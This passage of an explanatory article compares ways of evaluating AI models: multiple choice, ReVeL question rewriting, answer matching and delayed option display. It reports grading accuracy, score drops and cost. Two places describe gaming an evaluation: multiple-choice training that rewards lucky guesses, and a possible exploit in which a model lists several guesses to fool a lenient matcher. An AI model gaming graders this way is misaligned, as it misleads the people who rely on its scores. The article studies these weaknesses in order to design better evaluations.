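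The test also treats GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth. Zhang and colleagues justify this by noting that the judge agrees closely with people, and they use a single version of GPT-4o to avoid shifts between versions. But if GPT-4o favours a certain kind of answer, a multiple-choice ranking that corrects this bias would look worse in the test. The argument also assumes that a model judge ranks models reliably, which weakens the case for replacing the judge if only the ranking matters. Multiple choice would still have the advantage that its scores stay comparable over the years and take almost no computation.

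GPT-4o also wrote the options. To check whether the choice of generator matters, Zhang and colleagues generated questions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro too. The resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.90, so the choice has a small effect.

*OmniVCBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about cell biology experiments, asks the same questions in both formats. Across eleven models, the two sets of scores have a rank correlation of 0.964. Much of this correlation comes from the wide gap between proprietary and open models. Among the four proprietary models, the Pearson correlation is only 0.208. Four models are too few for a reliable estimate, but leaderboard readers are most likely to care about the order of these four.

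### ReVeL: rewriting multiple-choice questions

Removing the options often breaks a question. "Which of the following statements are true?" cannot be answered without the list of statements. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Multiple Choice* that only 44.1% of MMMU's 900 validation questions still work when the options are deleted. Their method, ReVeL, rewrites the questions instead of discarding them.

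The input is a question with its options and correct answer. A program first picks out the questions with numeric answers, and a language model sorts the rest into three types. A language model then rewrites each question using a prompt written for its type. The type also determines how the replies are graded:

| Type | What the rewritten question asks for | Grading | Share of MMMU | Share of MME-RealWorld |
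|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | Bare numbers, with the units stated in the question | Rule | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Keyword | One name or term, checked against a list of accepted variants | Rule | 33.5% | 55.7% |
| Per-option | "True" or "False" for every original option | Rule | 18.2% | 12.6% |
| Open | A short factual answer | Language model | 17.0% | 28.4% |

The researchers also rewrote MMLU-Pro and EMMA, a test of scientific reasoning about images. Across the four benchmarks, fixed rules could check between 70% and 96% of the rewritten questions.

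### Three rewritten questions

One original question describes a refrigeration cycle and asks for its coefficient of performance (the cooling it delivers per unit of power) and the power needed for 150 kW of cooling. The options are:

- A: 4.07 and 31.8 kW
- B: 4.97 and 33.8 kW
- C: 4.87 and 30.8 kW

A model can answer this question without knowing anything about refrigerants, because the power must equal 150 divided by the coefficient. That gives 36.9 kW for A, 30.2 for B and 30.8 for C, and only C's result matches its listed power. ReVeL keeps the description, removes the options and asks for two numbers separated by a comma, with the power in kilowatts. The reference answer becomes "4.87, 30.8". Removing the options eliminates the shortcut, and a program can still compare the numbers.

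Rewriting can also add a hint. Another question, about a painting, begins "Goya created this work while", and its options include exile in England, studying in Rome and working as court painter to the king of Spain. The rewritten version asks what professional position Goya held. The new wording makes exile and study unlikely answers even without the painting.

Per-option questions ask for a true or false verdict on each option instead of a free-form answer. One shows a view from a car with five statements about what the car is doing, and the reply must match "True, False, False, False, False" exactly. A model that rates two statements as plausible, but the correct one as more so, would get the original question right and the rewritten one wrong. This seems to happen often. When Liu, Li and colleagues rewrote MMMU-Pro questions this way, 63% to 86% of the wrong replies, depending on the model,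 marked more than one option as true.

### How accurate is the grading?

Liu, Li and colleagues graded 600 replies from three models, once with ReVeL and once with a language model alone (GPT-4.1 mini). ReVeL graded 98.5% of the replies correctly and GPT-4.1 mini 97.3%, a difference of about seven replies, which is too small to show that ReVeL is more accurate overall. ReVeL accepted 0.3% of wrong replies, compared with 2.0% for GPT-4.1 mini, which is a clearer improvement.

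On MMMU the language model did slightly better, 97.3% against 96.0%, because ReVeL rejected 6.8% of the correct replies. The researchers attribute most of the errors to the many ways of writing the same answer. A numerical range, for example, can contain a dash, a tilde or the word "to", and no list of accepted variants covers everything. The test also measures only how well ReVeL grades replies to the rewritten questions, so a rewrite that adds a hint, as the Goya question does, counts as a success if the program grades the replies correctly.

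### How far scores fall

GPT-5's score on MMMU fell from 79.2% on the original questions to 59.5% on the rewritten ones, and InternVL3-8B's fell from 60.0% to 32.1%. On EMMA, GPT-5 lost only 6 points. The ranking of the models changed much less than their scores. For the 14 models that the researchers tested without further training, the two MMMU rankings have a correlation of 0.91.

The formula used earlier for A-OKVQA implies that the options would have had to lead GPT-5 to the right answer on 49% of the questions it couldn't answer without them. Random guessing succeeds on about 22% of the questions in MMMU's validation set. The difference arises partly because the options helped GPT-5 and partly because rewriting made some questions harder, such as those that now require a judgment on every option. Liu, Li and colleagues call the whole drop score inflation, which probably overstates how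 much the options helped.

### Training on multiple-choice questions

Multiple-choice questions are also common in training data. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward when its final answer is correct, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as a correct solution. To see what this does, Liu, Li and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They then tested them on multiple-choice questions and on the ones that still make sense without options:

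| Benchmark and model | Multiple-choice, before → after | Free-form, before → after | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU, 3B | 46.6 → 50.9 | 11.8 → 11.6 | +4.5 |
| MMMU, 7B | 51.6 → 56.4 | 21.4 → 17.1 | +9.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, 3B | 39.5 → 47.4 | 21.1 → 20.4 | +8.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, 7B | 53.4 → 53.6 | 27.6 → 27.0 | +0.8 |

The gap widened in all four cases. The researchers conclude that the training harms free-form performance, but three of the four free-form scores fell by less than a point. The fourth, for the 7B model on MMMU, fell by 4.3 points, or about 17 of the roughly 400 questions that can be asked without options. The stronger finding is that multiple-choice scores rose by 4 to 8 points in three cases without any free-form improvement.

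Training on questions that ReVeL rewrote worked better. The 7B model's free-form score on the rewritten MMMU questions rose from 31.9% to 37.0%, and its multiple-choice score rose from 51.9% to 56.4%. The other training method produced the same final multiple-choice score, so a leaderboard with only multiple-choice questions would not show the difference.

### Answer matching

Answer matching is the simplest of the three designs. The model receives the question without options and answers in its own words. A second language model, the matcher, then receives the question, the reference answer and the reply, and outputs 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak and colleagues tell the matcher not to assess whether the reply is correct. The reply must contain everything in the reference answer but may be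 more specific, so "Labrador" matches "dog". Numbers must be within 1% of each other.

The researchers tested the method on text-only benchmarks. Two researchers graded 800 free-form replies to questions from MMLU-Pro and 792 replies to GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions. They used web searches and calculators, and compared each reply with the reference answer.

To measure agreement, they used Scott's π, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. If two graders agree on a share P₀ of the replies and accept shares *p* and *q* of them, then

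π = (P₀ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ), where Pₑ = ((p + q)/2)² + ((2 − p − q)/2)².

For a judge that accepts everything when 70% of replies are correct, Pₑ is 0.745 and π is about −0.18, worse than chance.

Qwen3-4B, a small open model that runs on an ordinary graphics card, did well as a matcher, agreeing with the two human graders nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Larger open models such as DeepSeek-V3 were within the range of human agreement. Judges that did not see the reference answer did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest ones' errors came from accepting wrong replies.

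The researchers also compared the formats on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can verify:

| Method | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching | 0.97 |
| A true/false verdict on each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Likelihood ranking | 0.07 |

The true/false method gave an average accuracy of about 50%, almost the same as answer matching's 52%, but the two methods often differed on which questions the model could solve. This matters for ReVeL because its per-option questions, which make up half of the rewritten EMMA, use a similar format. The low figure for likelihood ranking is less relevant to SEED-Bench, because recognising an object usually takes less step-by-step reasoning than solving a competition problem.

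### What answer matching costs

Answer matching needs an extra model call for every reply, but it can still cost less than multiple choice. Across 17 models, the total cost was no higher than that of multiple choice with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and it was lower with the smaller Llama-4-Scout. Most of the cost comes from the model being tested, which writes longer replies when it is given options. It often solves the problem first, finds that its answer isn't listed, and then tries again or goes through the options one by one.

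The larger drawback is that many questions must be discarded. Chandak and colleagues used a language model to remove MMLU-Pro questions that make no sense without options, which left about 5,500 of 12,000. They sampled 800 of these, and human graders agreed that only 493 were specific enough and had a single correct answer, so roughly 30% of the original benchmark is usable. Law, psychology and history shrank most, so the remaining test measures a different mix of knowledge. On GPQA-Diamond, 126 of 198 questions remained. The A-OKVQA experiment by Rosenthal and colleagues used no such filter, which may explain many of its low free-form scores.

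Chandak and colleagues also tested how much the options alone reveal. They trained Qwen3-4B to pick the correct option without seeing the question or the image, and it reached 51% on MMMU-Pro, where random guessing scores about 13%. Because the model was trained on the options from other questions in the same benchmark, the result shows how much information the options contain, but not how much of it an ordinary model uses. Some clues are easy to spot, as in one MMLU-Pro question where nine of the ten options have the unit "J/K" and the correct one is just "0".

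### Showing the options only at the end

A fourth approach keeps multiple-choice grading but hides the options while the model works. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure*, tested this on six video benchmarks using agents that search a video in several steps before answering. The agent first answers the question without options. The researchers then return to the last step of its work, show it the options and have it choose one, a method they call Option-Delayed Replay.

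They also scored the free-form answers in two other ways, with judges and by having a language model match each answer to the closest option. These are the results for one agent, Gaia, on EgoSchema, a benchmark of three-minute first-person videos:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Options visible from the start | 81.0% |
| Options shown at the last step | 80.8% |
| Free-form answer matched to the closest option | 72.8% |
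| Free-form answer judged by GPT-5.4 mini | 24.2% |
| Free-form answer judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.2% |

The last three rows show scores for the same free-form answers. The judges counted an answer as correct only if they rated it at least 80 out of 100, which is strict for questions about what happens over a whole video. Matching is much more lenient, because a vague answer only has to be closer to the correct option than to the other four. Most of the gap between 18% and 73% therefore comes from how strictly the answers were graded.

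Hiding the options until the end barely lowered the agents' scores, which stayed within 3.4 points of ordinary multiple choice across all 18 combinations of agent and benchmark. The agents therefore hadn't needed the options to search the video. But the options can still help at the last step. Gaia scored 44.4% on EgoSchema without any video, more than twice the random rate of 20%, and delaying the options doesn't remove that advantage.

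### Subjectivity, instability and cost

None of the three main designs removes the grader's judgement entirely, but they put it in different places:

| | AutoConverter | ReVeL | Answer matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where judgement remains | Writing and checking the options | Rewriting, accepted variants, and 4–28% of the grading | Choosing usable questions and matching every reply |
| What can still change a score | Layout, order and choice extraction | Answer format, and the judge for open questions | The matcher's version and prompt |
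| Main cost | Many model calls per question, once | A few model calls per question, once, and some judging | One short model call per reply |

AutoConverter's judgements are the easiest to inspect because they are made once and produce a fixed list of questions that anyone can read. Assuming one call per role and step, converting one question takes at least 17 calls to GPT-4o (five proposals, five reviews, five revisions, a selection and a check), or about 160,000 calls for all 9,450 questions. After that, grading takes almost no computation. It still needs a rule for replies that don't clearly name an option, which Hasan and Lwowski found in 29% to 37% of cases among small open multimodal models.

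ReVeL's rules always produce the same grade for the same reply, but they depend on the model following the requested format, so a reply with the right two numbers in the wrong order fails. Chandak and colleagues compared three open matchers, which no company can withdraw, and found no significant changes in the ranking of the models, though the order was not identical. In the video experiment, by contrast, switching between two proprietary judges changed the accuracy computed from the same answers by up to 11.9 points.

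A matcher may also be easier to fool. The prompt lets a reply contain additional correct answers, so a model might gain points by listing several guesses. Chandak and colleagues did not test this, but they suggest also publishing multiple-choice scores, so that a model would arouse suspicion if it did well only with the matcher.

### Which questions each method excludes

AutoConverter can convert almost any question that has a reference answer to multiple choice. VMCBench includes questions from MM-Vet, whose answers can be long. The students' check removed fewer than 5% of the converted questions. But conversion changes the ability that some questions test, because a question that asked the model to write a description now asks it to recognise one.

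Answer matching still requires the model to produce an answer, but it excludes questions with several good answers. It also doesn't suit translation or summarization, because no short reference can cover every good reply.

ReVeL excludes fewer questions than the other method that removes options, because it turns the difficult ones into true/false questions. *DatBench* (2026) converts many multiple-choice benchmarks to free-form but leaves three in their original format. LogicVista, a set of visual puzzles, keeps its options because they are pictures, and a model that replies in text can't draw the next picture in a sequence. MMBench and MME-RealWorld keep theirs because many of their questions are unclear without them. Some ask how many objects are in a crowded scene. The options test whether a model can tell dozens from hundreds, and requiring an exact count would add noise. ReVeL does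 rewrite MME-RealWorld, so a model's score on the rewritten version depends partly on whether DatBench is right about these questions.
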